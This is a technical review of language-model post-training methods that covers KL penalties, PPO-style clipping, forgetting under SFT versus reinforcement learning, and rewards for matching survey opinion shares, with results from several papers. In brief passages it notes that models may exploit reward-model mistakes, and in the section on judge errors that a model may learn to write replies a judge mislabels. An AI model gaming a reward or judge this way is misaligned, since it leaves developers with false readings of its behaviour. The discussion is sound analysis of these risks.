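Critics of the Bayesian reading object that a model trained by reinforcement learning is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and that the best action is not random. If a developer wants ten different story ideas, the reward should favour variety, for instance by scoring an idea lower the more it resembles earlier ones. On this view, staying near the distribution of internet text is only a rough substitute for the real aim, though it may help the model keep exploring and stop it from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Defenders reply that feedback on hard questions may never be reliable enough to optimise freely, and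 that staying close to existing data makes sense if the aim is to predict the world.

The objection is convincing for a council chatbot that has to give one good reply, but much weaker for a simulated town, where the researcher wants the variation. The Bayesian reading doesn't make 90/8/2 a good target for the simulation either, because evidence should correct a bad prior, and rewarding popularity moves this one further from the town's actual distribution.

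### Limits on each update

A KL penalty usually compares the model with a fixed reference. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) instead compares it with the version from just before the current update, and caps the KL divergence between the two. The cap is awkward to enforce, so proximal policy optimisation (PPO) replaces it with clipping. PPO divides each word's new probability by its old one and removes the incentive to move this ratio outside a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2.

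Clipping slows a model's change but doesn't limit how far the model can eventually move from its starting point. If ten updates each cut the probability of "never" by 20%, it would fall from 10% to about 1%.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied clipping to SFT. Ordinary SFT keeps raising the probability of every word in the example answers. Here, a word stops contributing to an update once its probability exceeds 1.28 times its probability under a recent copy of the model. Training keeps refreshing that copy, because a fixed one would restrict how much the model could learn from the data.

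The researchers trained two models on long worked solutions to mathematics problems, then tested them on mathematics and other tasks. One comparison added a KL penalty to ordinary SFT, and another used ordinary SFT as a warm-up before clipping. The results for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct are below, and higher scores are better.

| Training | Mathematics average | Average on other tests | Instruction following |
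|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 52.7 | 78.1 |
| SFT | 36.8 | 50.5 | 33.5 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 34.5 | 49.3 | 34.2 |
| Warm-up, then proximal SFT | 38.4 | 53.5 | 33.1 |
| Proximal SFT | 35.9 | 59.3 | 69.8 |

Proximal SFT learned nearly as much mathematics as ordinary SFT and kept most of the model's ability to follow instructions. Adding a KL penalty to ordinary SFT preserved barely more of that ability than ordinary SFT alone. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern, with its instruction-following score falling from 73.9 to 54.4 after ordinary SFT but only to 73.0 after proximal SFT. The warm-up result suggests that the ordinary SFT phase caused the loss, leaving little for clipping to preserve afterward.

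Zhu and colleagues also tracked the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities. Under ordinary SFT, with or without the KL penalty, entropy fell markedly after each pass through the data. Under proximal SFT, it changed more smoothly and did not collapse over about ten passes. This is good evidence that clipping prevents some overconfidence, but not that the model matches any population, since a model that answers 10/30/60 has the same entropy as the town despite distributing its answers differently.

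### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

Some training methods keep a model near its starting point without any explicit limit. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or using software tools. They trained some with SFT and others with reinforcement learning, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. As the reinforcement learning versions improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed. The SFT versions also improved at the new task, but their scores on the unrelated benchmarks fell.

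The proposed explanation is that a task usually has many solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one near the starting model. It is on-policy, meaning it trains on answers the current model writes, so it mostly reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose the reference model answers "every Sunday" 90% of the time, "some Sundays" 8% and "never" 2%, and a reward accepts the first two answers but rejects "never". The nearest solution is about 92/8/0, and the KL divergence from it to the reference is only 0.02. Always answering "some Sundays" gets the same reward with a divergence of 2.53, and SFT will train the model to do this if the data contain no other answer. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the nearest solution.

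The researchers tested this explanation on a small image network that had to label even digits with any even number and odd digits with any odd number. Forgetting depended closely on the KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one, measured on the new task. A curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the image network and 71% in the language models. When they chose SFT labels that minimised the divergence, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The distribution a model ends up with therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm used to train it.

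Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general-knowledge questions, using a larger model's answers for SFT. Average accuracy on other tasks fell by 38.5 points after SFT but rose by 0.2 after reinforcement learning, which also produced larger gains on the new task. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. SFT caused far less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. They also found that KL divergence was not always linked to forgetting.

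A smaller experiment also complicates that link. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than SFT did, even though it moved the model's outputs further from the original. It also preserved 72.5% of the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that the original model relied on for the task, compared with 59.0% for SFT. However, the researchers measured KL divergence on the old tasks, while the rule in *RL's Razor* concerns KL divergence on the new task. Their reinforcement learning also started from the SFT model, so they did not compare the two methods from the same starting point.

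The content of the training data can explain part of SFT's disadvantage. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* analyses a simplified case with one old behaviour and one new one. SFT trains a model to match how often each behaviour appears in its data, so the old behaviour disappears unless the data include examples of it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an advantage in this analysis because its target distribution already includes the old behaviour.

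The source of the SFT answers also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned two models on answers from Qwen3-32B. Forgetting was much broader in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, which belongs to the same model family as Qwen3-32B. On GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test outside the training domain, the fine-tuned Qwen model even outscored the models trained with reinforcement learning.

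Nearly all of this evidence concerns test scores, and a model can keep its scores while its answers become less varied. The solution closest to the reference model would keep that model's odds between equally good answers, but in practice training often fails to reach it. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to sampling noise. Suppose two good answers each have a 50% share, and a random batch moves them to 60/40 or 40/60 with equal probability. Each answer's expected share is still 50%, but entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.67 nats either way. These drops in entropy accumulate over many updates, and an answer that stops appearing in the batches gets no further reward.

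Huang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, expected entropy falls when a model trains repeatedly on its own answers and all of them are rewarded equally. Their evidence that the same sampling noise causes collapse in reinforcement learning is less direct. If it does, that would help explain why most ordinary runs settled on a single number in the experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, which rewarded 1 and 2 equally.

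### What a tight limit costs

A penalty that prevents unwanted change also resists the change the developer wants. Suppose a council wants its chatbot to give a neutral reply, which the reference model gives 1% of the time. The reward is 1 for that reply and 0 for any other. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the optimum raises the neutral reply's share to only 2.7%. With β = 0.1, the share is 99.6%. But if the reference model gives the neutral reply only once in a million times, β = 0.1 raises its share to just 2.2%. A weak base model therefore needs a weaker penalty, and it also has less worth preserving.

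Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, found this trade-off in a very small model that had to find routes through a network of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, the model learned to solve every training problem but ended up with only one route for each. With the penalty, it kept many routes but made more mistakes, and a stronger penalty increased both effects. They conclude that the penalty helps when the base model is already capable and can limit learning when it isn't.

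A fixed reference also contains nothing the model learns later. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, found that a model can lose progress it made earlier in reinforcement learning even when the set of problems never changes. As the model changes, its answers change, and so do the problems that provide a useful training signal. If it stops producing correct answers to a problem, training has no correct answers to that problem to reward.

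After standard reinforcement learning on mathematics without a KL penalty, Qwen3-8B-Base's final success rate on a problem was, on average, 17.5 percentage points below its best rate on that problem during training. Replay, which keeps training the model on its earlier correct answers, reduced this gap to 4.5 points and raised final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%. The share of problems that the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts also rose, from 68.8% to 75.5%.

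Shen and colleagues then compared replay with a KL penalty toward the starting model. On programming, where the base model could already, within 64 attempts, solve nearly everything it would ever solve, the penalty preserved most of that ability. On mathematics, where the base model had more to learn, the penalty led to more forgetting and smaller gains than replay. It also did not consistently prevent collapse with larger updates.

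### Holding only the correct answers in place

Huang and colleagues propose a narrower limit for tasks where a program can check the answers. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 18% of the time, by another 2% of the time, and fails the other 80%. The ideal change would remove the failures and keep the nine-to-one ratio between the methods, giving 90% and 10%. An ordinary KL penalty treats this change as large, with a divergence of 1.61 nats, even though it only removes the failures.

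Their conditional KL penalty compares only the distributions among correct answers:

KL(π⁺‖π_ref⁺)

Here π⁺ is the trained model's distribution restricted to correct answers and rescaled, and π_ref⁺ is the same for the reference model. The penalty is zero for the change just described. In training, the method calculates the logarithm of current probability divided by reference probability for each correct answer in a group of samples, then subtracts the average of these values. A gain that all correct answers share cancels out, so the method penalizes only correct answers that have gained more than average. It does not penalize wrong answers.

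The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems with each penalty. A strong ordinary penalty severely limited the gain in accuracy. When the two penalties preserved similar variety among correct answers, the conditional penalty consistently gave higher accuracy, including over 20 passes through the data. With no penalty, the model did better on problems like those in training but collapsed on much harder ones. The conditional penalty did not preserve variety perfectly, because changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others.

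Like the ordinary penalty, the conditional penalty keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among the answers it protects. An opinion survey has no wrong answers to discard, so if the developer accepts all three library answers, the two penalties are identical and pull the model toward 90/8/2. To hold it at the town's 60/30/10 split, the developer has to fit the reference model to that split first or put the split into the training objective.

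## Can a model be trained toward chosen shares and still be optimised for quality?

A developer can put chosen shares into the training objective and still reward good answers, because how often a model takes a position is separate from how well it argues for it. The mathematics behind this is sound, but the experiments are small and few of them measure quality in any ordinary sense.

### The nearest model with the right averages

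Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, set out a general method for controlling shares. The developer chooses features that a program can detect in a text, such as whether a biography is about a woman, and specifies how common each feature should be across all the model's outputs. Statisticians call these requirements moment constraints. Many models would satisfy them, including one that only ever wrote two biographies, one of a woman and one of a man. The method therefore looks for the model with the smallest KL divergence to the base model, which has the form

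p(x) ∝ a(x) × exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + …)

Here a(x) is the base model's probability for the text x, each φ is 1 if the text has a particular feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each λ is set so that the feature's average matches its target.

Suppose 10% of the base model's biographies are about women and the developer wants 50%. The method multiplies the odds by 9, from 1:9 to 1:1, so λ is ln 9, or about 2.20. Each biography of a woman becomes five times as likely, and each of the others becomes five-ninths as likely. The relative odds of any two biographies of women stay the same, so the model keeps its range and fluency.

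If a reference model answers the library question 85/10/5, the same formula would move it to the town's 60/30/10 by multiplying the three probabilities by 0.71, 3 and 2. The logarithms of these multipliers are the same rewards that would make the town's split the RLHF optimum at β = 1. With several overlapping features, dividing the target shares by the current ones no longer gives the right multipliers. Khalifa and colleagues instead draw a large batch of texts from the base model, weight each text by the exponential term, and adjust the λs until the weighted averages match the targets.

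The formula gives the relative probability of any two complete texts, but it can't produce text word by word, so a language model has to learn to imitate it. A model generates sample texts, and each is weighted by its value under the formula divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Training then raises the probability of each text in proportion to its weight. In the example, a biography of a woman would at first count nine times as much as any other. This training is close to SFT on a reweighted data set, and it would be exactly SFT if the samples already came from the target distribution.

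Both parts of the method come from earlier work. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing the least specific distribution that fits a set of known averages, which is the same rule with a uniform distribution as the base. Parshakova and colleagues published the training step in 2019. Khalifa and colleagues made it faster for rare features by replacing the model that supplies the samples with the model in training whenever the latter gets closer to the target.

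The method was tested on a version of GPT-2 that wrote biographies, only 7.4% of them about women. Training with a target of 50% raised that share to about 36%. A second experiment had four targets at once. Biographies of people in science rose from 1.5% to about 20%, and biographies of people in art rose from about 10% to 32%, both against a target of 40%. Business and sports ended within two points of their 10% targets. Every share moved in the right direction, but those that needed large increases ended well below their targets.

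Khalifa and colleagues also compared their method with an early form of RLHF on tasks where every text should have some feature. When the aim was very positive text, a model trained by RLHF with a KL penalty produced one sentence 4,418 times in 10,000 samples and another 3,560 times. The optimum of that objective keeps the base model's relative probabilities for equally positive sentences, so the repetition came from the training rather than the objective. Across 17 such tasks, their method produced more varied text than RLHF but a slightly lower average reward.

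Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, proposed two other training losses for the same problem. One adds a penalty for missing the targets, and the other turns the targets into rewards. They report large reductions in error with hundreds of simultaneous constraints and models of up to nine billion parameters.

Dierking and colleagues point out that neither method allows for a separate reward. A developer could use either one to set the mix of library answers, but not to train for better-argued answers at the same time.

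### Adding a reward

Dierking and colleagues start from the RLHF objective and add a limit. Let p be the share of the model's responses that express each perspective, and q the developer's target shares. Training maximises the usual reward minus the KL penalty, subject to KL(p‖q) being no larger than a chosen tolerance. A hard limit is awkward to enforce, so they replace it with a second penalty:

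average of r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref) − γ KL(p‖q)

They write both penalties with inverse weights, but here β and γ multiply the penalties directly, so a larger γ keeps the shares closer to the target. For any tolerance above zero that is tight enough to affect the solution, some value of γ gives the same result as the hard limit.

Their first theorem describes what happens to individual responses. If response y expresses perspective s, its best probability is

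π*(y) = π_RLHF(y) × p*(s) / p_RLHF(s)

where π_RLHF is the model that RLHF alone would produce, p_RLHF is its mix of perspectives, and p* is the best mix under the limit. The correction multiplies every response within a perspective by the same number. Suppose RLHF has taught a chatbot to give reasons, so that 90% of its "never" replies mention the cost of Sunday staff and 10% are curt. Raising "never" from 2% of replies to 10% makes both kinds more common, and 90% of the "never" replies still mention the cost.

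The proof uses the fact that maximising the RLHF objective under any constraint is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from π_RLHF. This divergence is the sum of two parts, the divergence between the two models' mixes of perspectives and the average divergence within each perspective. The constraint applies only to the mix, so the second part can be zero.

The second theorem gives the mix itself:

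p*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α, with α = γ/(β + γ)

This is a weighted geometric average of the RLHF mix and the target. If RLHF alone would give 78/20/2, the target is 60/30/10 and the two penalties have equal weight, α is one half and the result is about 70/25/5. A tolerance of 0.03 nats would produce the same mix. A tolerance of 0.1 nats would leave 78/20/2 unchanged, because that mix already satisfies it, and a tolerance of zero would give exactly 60/30/10.

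The table shows the optimum when the reference model already matches the town and each answer's reward is the logarithm of its share.

| Weight on the shares (γ) | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (RLHF alone) | 78/20/2 | 99.95/0.05/0 |
| 1 | 70/25/5 | 77/20/3 |
| 10 | 62/29/9 | 62/29/9 |

Under ordinary RLHF, the less popular answers vanish as β shrinks, but fixing γ prevents this. Dierking and colleagues show that each perspective's share then approaches a value proportional to q(s) × exp(M(s)/γ), where M(s) is the highest reward available within that perspective. In the library example with γ = 1, the shares approach 78/20/2, so "Never" keeps 2%, a fifth of its target share.

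Matching the target shares exactly reduces the reward, after counting the KL penalty, by β times the KL divergence from the target to the RLHF mix. In the example, the reduction is 0.12 units at β = 1. It is larger when the reward is much lower for a perspective that the target preserves. There is no reduction if the reward does not depend on which perspective a reply takes and the reference model already has the right mix.

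These results assume that every response expresses exactly one perspective, that the target gives each perspective some weight, that the model can represent any distribution, and that each prompt can be treated separately. A real training run breaks most of these assumptions.

### Rewards that depend on the model's current shares

In reinforcement learning, rewarding each answer by its survey share does not train a model to match those shares. If "every Sunday" earns 0.6, "some Sundays" 0.3 and "never" 0.1, always answering "every Sunday" earns the highest possible average, 0.60, while matching the town earns only 0.46. Accuracy favours a narrow model for the same reason. Adding a KL penalty only reduces the problem. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the three answers equal probability, the optimal model still answers "every Sunday" 94.7% of the time, "some Sundays" 4.7% and "never"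 0.6%.

A workable reward has to fall as the model overuses an answer. Stance-distribution matching, the practical method that Dierking and colleagues propose, uses the logarithm of the target share divided by the model's current share. Ma and colleagues subtract the current share from the human share. For a model that answers 85/10/5, the rewards are:

| | Every Sunday | Some Sundays | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
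| Logarithm of the ratio | −0.35 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Difference | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

All of these rewards are zero when the model matches the town. The logarithmic reward depends on the ratio between the model's share and the target, so "never" gets a large reward for being at half its target. The difference-based reward is small because "never" is only five points short. For ordered scales, Ma and colleagues instead use differences between running totals, as Wasserstein-1 distance does. The rewards are then −0.30, −0.05 and 0, and "never" has the highest because it is furthest from the overused end of the scale.

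Stance-distribution matching needs two language-model judges. The first rates each prompt from 0 to 3 by how differently people with opposing values would answer it. Only responses to prompts rated 2 or 3 receive the extra logarithmic reward. The second judge places each response on a seven-point scale between two opposing positions, or flags it as malformed if, for example, it refuses or never answers the question. Each batch contains eight prompts, and the model writes eight responses to each. The software keeps a running tally of roughly the last 256 ratings and adds this reward to the reward model's score. Malformed responses always earn less than usable ones.

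The tally pools all the relevant prompts, because estimating a separate mix for each prompt would take far more samples. A model could therefore answer every question one-sidedly and still meet the target, as long as it took different sides on different questions. Dierking and colleagues argue that the pooled mix is the more natural aim for a deployed assistant, where few people send the same request repeatedly. That mix is the wrong aim for a simulated survey, which needs 60/30/10 on the library question itself.

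They tested the method in two runs with a version of Llama 3 8B, using questions about everyday decisions that reflect cultural values. In each run, a reward model favoured one side of one value, and the developer's target applied to another value. In the first run, the model's probability of taking the rewarded side (competitive achievement) rose from 43% to 97%. On deference to authority, where the target had opinions at both ends of the scale, the KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second run, the probability of taking the rewarded side (indulgence) rose from 82% to 91%, and the divergence on individualism fell from 1.12 to 0.67. Many questions about individualism also involved indulgence, so the two rewards conflicted, which partly limited the improvement on individualism.

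The runs show that a model can respond to target shares and a reward at once, although both mixes remained some way from their targets. They are weak evidence about quality because the reward was for taking a side. Rewarding clear or accurate writing would be a more useful test, and probably an easier one, because it would conflict less with the target. The targets were also invented for the experiment rather than taken from a survey.

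Ma and colleagues tested their distribution reward on survey answers, where the competing aim is to predict each respondent's answer correctly. They trained Qwen3-4B to answer as individual Americans in Pew polls. Each prompt described up to 12 of the respondent's traits, and the software kept a running estimate of the model's shares for each question within each group, such as Republicans or people over 65. The total reward combined a term based on the difference between these estimates and the human shares, a point for matching the respondent's answer, and a small bonus for correct formatting. They compared this method with the same training without the distribution reward, and with soft-label fine-tuning on group shares. The results are averages over three runs.

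| Training | Accuracy | Jensen–Shannon | Group correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Questions seen in training, new respondents* | | | |
| Accuracy reward only | 51.6% | 0.104 | 0.301 |
| Accuracy and distribution rewards | 52.4% | 0.068 | 0.329 |
| Soft-label fine-tuning | 47.2% | 0.008 | 0.077 |
| *New questions* | | | |
| Accuracy reward only | 53.5% | 0.103 | 0.310 |
| Accuracy and distribution rewards | 53.1% | 0.088 | 0.328 |
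| Soft-label fine-tuning | 45.9% | 0.031 | 0.062 |

The distribution reward reduced the divergence by about a third on familiar questions and by 15% on new ones, with no clear change in accuracy. Soft-label fine-tuning came far closer to the human shares, but its low group correlation (the distinctive profile correlation) shows that it lost most of the differences between groups. This may be because each training prompt described a whole person, while the target shares belonged to just one of that person's groups, which the software picked at random.

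The distribution reward also can't correct a model when all its sampled answers to a prompt are the same. For each prompt, training compares eight sampled answers and updates the model only on differences in their rewards. If all eight are "every Sunday" and equally well formatted, the differences are zero, even though the model's shares are wrong. The reward can therefore restrain a collapse in progress much more easily than it can reverse a complete one. Ma and colleagues tried only one weighting of the rewards, so it is unknown how much a closer match would reduce accuracy.

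### Choosing a position before writing

Another approach is to have the model first output a label for a position, and then write text to fit it. The developer can train the label probabilities directly toward the target shares, as with a multiple-choice survey, and use preference training for the text.

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) introduced this as Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO) in *No Preference Left Behind*, where they call the position a belief. The loss combines a KL divergence between the model's label probabilities and the group's real shares with a DPO loss in which every comparison includes a belief. The better reply is the one that argues for closing on Sundays if the belief is "never", and the one that argues for opening if it is "every Sunday". Comparisons that contradict each other in a pooled data set are therefore consistent here, because they belong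 to different beliefs.

Yao and colleagues first examined how ordinary DPO handles such contradictions. As training went on, the gap between preferred and rejected replies widened for majority views. For minority views the gap was negative and became more so, meaning that training favoured the replies those people had rejected.

They then tested GDPO on questions from international opinion surveys, using replies that GPT-3.5 wrote to express each answer. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance from the real shares, which is normally the square root of the divergence. For American opinions and the small model Pythia-2.8B, it was 0.122 after SFT, 0.352 after DPO and 0.068 after GDPO. The three methods ranked in the same order for Pakistan and South Africa, and for the smaller GPT-2 Large. GDPO also did best on film reviews, where the belief was a star rating and the text had to justify it.

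However, the distance is calculated from the labels, not the text that readers see. GPT-4o judged that only 58% of the GDPO model's replies about American opinions expressed the belief stated before them. This was better than the 47% after SFT or DPO, but the mix of opinions in the replies could still differ considerably from the mix of labels. The models were weak even for 2024, and a stronger one would probably follow its own labels better.

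GDPO requires data that identify the belief behind each reply, which most preference datasets don't include. Yao and colleagues suggest using software to infer the belief. They also trained a separate model for each country.

Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) built on this design in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*. Their labels stood for a gender, a race or a sentiment, and the prompts concerned people in 39 occupations. They replaced DPO with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a related method that trains on single responses marked as desirable or undesirable instead of on compared pairs. The targets were either official employment figures or an even split.

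Error here is the average gap between the model's share and the target share for each attribute. Across four models, it averaged 0.22 to 0.28 before training, 0.10 to 0.14 after SFT on examples in the target proportions, and 0.08 to 0.12 with the paper's own method. After DPO it was 0.31 to 0.33. In every test with an even target for gender, DPO had an error of 0.50, which means the model produced only one gender in each test.

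Jiang and colleagues take this collapse as confirmation that preference training seeks a single best response, but that explanation is incomplete. When as many comparisons favour one response as the other, DPO's ideal solution keeps the reference model's odds between them, so something in the training process must have caused the collapse. Replacing KTO with DPO in their own method also produced errors of 0.50 in some tests, even with the KL loss on the labels.

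The improvement did not carry over to the gender of characters in longer text. When the models wrote stories about a day in the life of someone in a given occupation, no method consistently reduced the gender error. For Llama-3.1-8B with an even target for American occupations, the error was 0.38 before training and 0.37 after. Sentiment was easier to control, and the same model's sentiment error fell from 0.35 to 0.22. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model's existing associations between gender and occupation become harder to override as the text gets longer.

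Their only evidence on quality comes from checks for side effects. The scores of two Qwen models changed by no more than 2.4 points on tests of knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness and instruction following. KTO rewards a response for fitting its label, so a dull story about a female engineer counts as much as a good one.

### When comparisons are the only data

All of these methods need a separate source for the shares. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*) asked how much of a population's split a developer can recover from pairwise comparisons alone, without knowing who made them. They aim for population-proportional alignment, which requires each answer's probability to be at least some fixed fraction of the share of people who rank it first. If that fraction is 1, the model's probabilities match the first-choice shares exactly.

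Exact matching would be simple with full rankings, because the model could pick a random person and give that person's favourite answer. Comparisons don't contain enough information for this. In one hypothetical town, half the residents rank the library answers "every Sunday", "some Sundays", "never", and the other half rank them in reverse. In a second town, half prefer "some Sundays", then "every Sunday", then "never", and the other half have the reverse order. "Some Sundays" is nobody's favourite in the first town and the favourite of half the residents in the second, but every comparison is a tie in both, so no method can distinguish the towns using comparisons alone.

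The comparisons do narrow the possibilities. An answer's share of first choices can't exceed its lowest share in any comparison, because everyone who ranks it first prefers it to each alternative. Suppose "every Sunday" beats "some Sundays" by 60 to 40 and "never" by 75 to 25, and "some Sundays" beats "never" by 90 to 10. First choices can then be at most 60% for "every Sunday", 40% for "some Sundays" and 10% for "never". Since the shares add up to 100%, "every Sunday" must have at least 50% and "some Sundays" at least 30%. Scaling the three upper limits to add up to 100% gives 55/36/9, which is close to the true 60/30/10 and gives every answer at least 91% of its true share.

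Kim and colleagues build their algorithm on the set of population splits that the comparisons allow. They prove that the algorithm satisfies three other conditions. First, an answer never loses probability because people rank it higher. Second, the model favours an answer that everyone prefers. Third, no group smaller than the whole population can misreport its preferences to make the model always give its favourite answer. RLHF without a KL penalty fails both the proportionality condition and this third one. When two answers are almost tied, a tiny swing in opinion completely reverses its output.

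A setting in the algorithm lets the developer move gradually from proportional shares toward always giving the answer that beats every other in a majority vote. This trades off matching a population against serving its majority. The approach counts only first choices, so a compromise that is everyone's second choice gets no credit.

In this literature, "distributional" sometimes refers to rewards rather than a population. Alignment via Optimal Transport, a preference method from 2024, compares the distribution of rewards for preferred responses with the distribution for rejected ones, and trains the model so that the preferred responses have higher rewards at every quantile. It has no target for how many people hold each view.

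### Who sets the target

None of these methods can determine what the shares should be. Yao and colleagues let the developer measure them from data or set them for fairness. The choice of shares can matter more than the training method. In the employment figures that Jiang and colleagues use, women make up 21% of American software developers, while an untrained model in their tests made 8% of its software developers women. A labour-market simulation should aim for 21%, but a publisher of school reading books might prefer 50%. Jiang and colleagues warn that copying real shares can reinforce existing inequality, and they leave the decision to whoever builds the application.

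Even a target taken from a survey involves choices. Ma and colleagues use the raw answers of Pew's panel without the weights that correct for who takes part, so their model learns to match the panel rather than the American public. The developer also decides how to categorise opinions, which prompts the target applies to and how much deviation to tolerate. If the library chatbot's categories are only "open" and "closed", training can preserve that split even as the model replaces "some Sundays" with "every Sunday".

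### When the judge is wrong

Training matches the shares that a classifier or judge reports, so labelling errors move the real shares away from the target. Suppose the target is 60% "every Sunday", 30% "some Sundays" and 10% "never", and the judge's only error is to label 5% of "every Sunday" replies as "never". When the reported shares match the target, the real mix is about 63/30/7, so a 5% error rate on the most common answer has cut the rarest by almost a third. If the judge's only error is instead to label a fifth of "never" replies as "some Sundays", training will raise the real share of "never" to 12.5% to compensate.

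A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them. In the first case, aiming for 57/30/13 on the judge's labels would produce a real mix of 60/30/10. To estimate the rates, people have to label a sample of replies from every perspective, including the rare ones.

The correction holds only while the error rates stay the same, and training can change them. Training rewards any reply that the judge labels "never", so the model may learn to write replies that get this label without clearly taking that position. In stance-distribution matching, the same judge rates responses during training and in the final evaluation, so part of a reported improvement could come from such replies. Dierking and colleagues say that their results show movement toward the target only as their judge measures it, and they propose testing the method with better-validated judges. If the judge that selects prompts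 wrongly passes over a question, that question gets no distribution reward, and the reward model alone determines which answers remain.

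## What happens to survey answers when the methods are compared?

In theory, SFT on survey answers moves a model toward the frequencies with which people gave each answer, while preference-based fine-tuning and rewards for accuracy concentrate it on a few answers. In most experiments that compare the methods, SFT comes closer to the human frequencies. The main exception is Ziaei's study, where DPO came closer than SFT. That study mostly recorded only each model's most likely answer, which hides much of the distribution that SFT might preserve.

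### A test across 12 countries

Ziaei used answers to the World Values Survey from Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Ziaei trained the models on fifteen questions and tested them on six others. The test questions covered the importance of family, men as political leaders, confidence in religious institutions, confidence in the government, homosexuality and domestic violence. The last two have ten-point scales and the others four-point scales.

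Each prompt described one respondent in about 60 words. It gave the person's age, gender, country and religion, and summarised how traditional, trusting and active in the community they were. One described a 68-year-old Roman Catholic man in Australia who respects authority and is open to strangers. The model replied with a number on the question's scale, chosen by greedy decoding.

The study calculated the Wasserstein-1 distance and the dispersion ratio separately for each question in each country, then averaged each measure. The ratio therefore measures disagreement among people in the same country. The distance is in scale points, so an error on a ten-point question can affect the average much more than one on a four-point question.

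### One model through post-training

Tulu 3 is a published series of training stages that starts from the base model Llama 3.1 70B and ends with reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Ziaei tested the model after each stage, before any training on the World Values Survey.

| Stage | Accuracy | Wasserstein-1 | Dispersion ratio | Ratio, five Western countries | Ratio, other seven |
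|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| SFT | 51.2% | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| DPO | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Most of the spread disappeared at the SFT stage, which trained the model on general instructions rather than survey answers. DPO restored a little of it. Accuracy hardly changed. The amount of spread lost depends on the training recipe. For example, Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct, another post-trained version of the same base model, had a ratio of 0.71.

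The size of the first drop is uncertain because the base model received a different prompt. The base model has no chat format, so it had to complete a short survey form, while the three later models received instructions to simulate a respondent. This difference doesn't affect comparisons among the later models.

Some of the base model's extra variety was unhelpful. Its answers varied more than people's did, and its average error was 1.12 scale points, compared with 0.93 after SFT. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratio of 0.87 was closer to 1 than any other post-trained model's, but its Wasserstein distance of 0.89 was among the worst.

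### Fine-tuning on the survey itself

Ziaei then trained Qwen 3.5 9B on the 15 training questions in four ways. SFT used each respondent's own answer. DPO treated that answer as preferred and a different answer from another respondent as rejected, so its preference pairs came from people's survey answers rather than from their judgments of which replies they liked.

The other two runs used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. One run rewarded answers that exactly matched the respondent's and penalised others according to how far off they were. The other rewarded each answer according to how common it was in the respondent's country. A fifth run applied DPO to the 70B Tulu model, starting from the version produced by Tulu's own DPO stage.

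| Model and training | Accuracy | Wasserstein-1 | Dispersion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B, before survey training | 38.4% | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| SFT | 52.9% | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| DPO | 53.0% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| GRPO, accuracy reward | 38.6% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| GRPO, frequency reward | 47.5% | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Tulu 70B, before survey training | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| DPO | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 |

SFT and DPO raised Qwen's accuracy by about the same amount. DPO reduced the spread of Qwen's answers more than SFT did, but left their distributions closer to the human ones. This is possible because answers can shift toward the part of the scale that people choose while becoming less varied.

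The difference in spread between SFT and DPO depends heavily on the question about domestic violence, where the SFT model's ratio was 1.32 and the DPO model's was 1.02. The SFT model's answers to that question were too varied, but this makes its average ratio look better. Across the other five questions, the average ratios were almost the same, at 0.56 for SFT and 0.54 for DPO.

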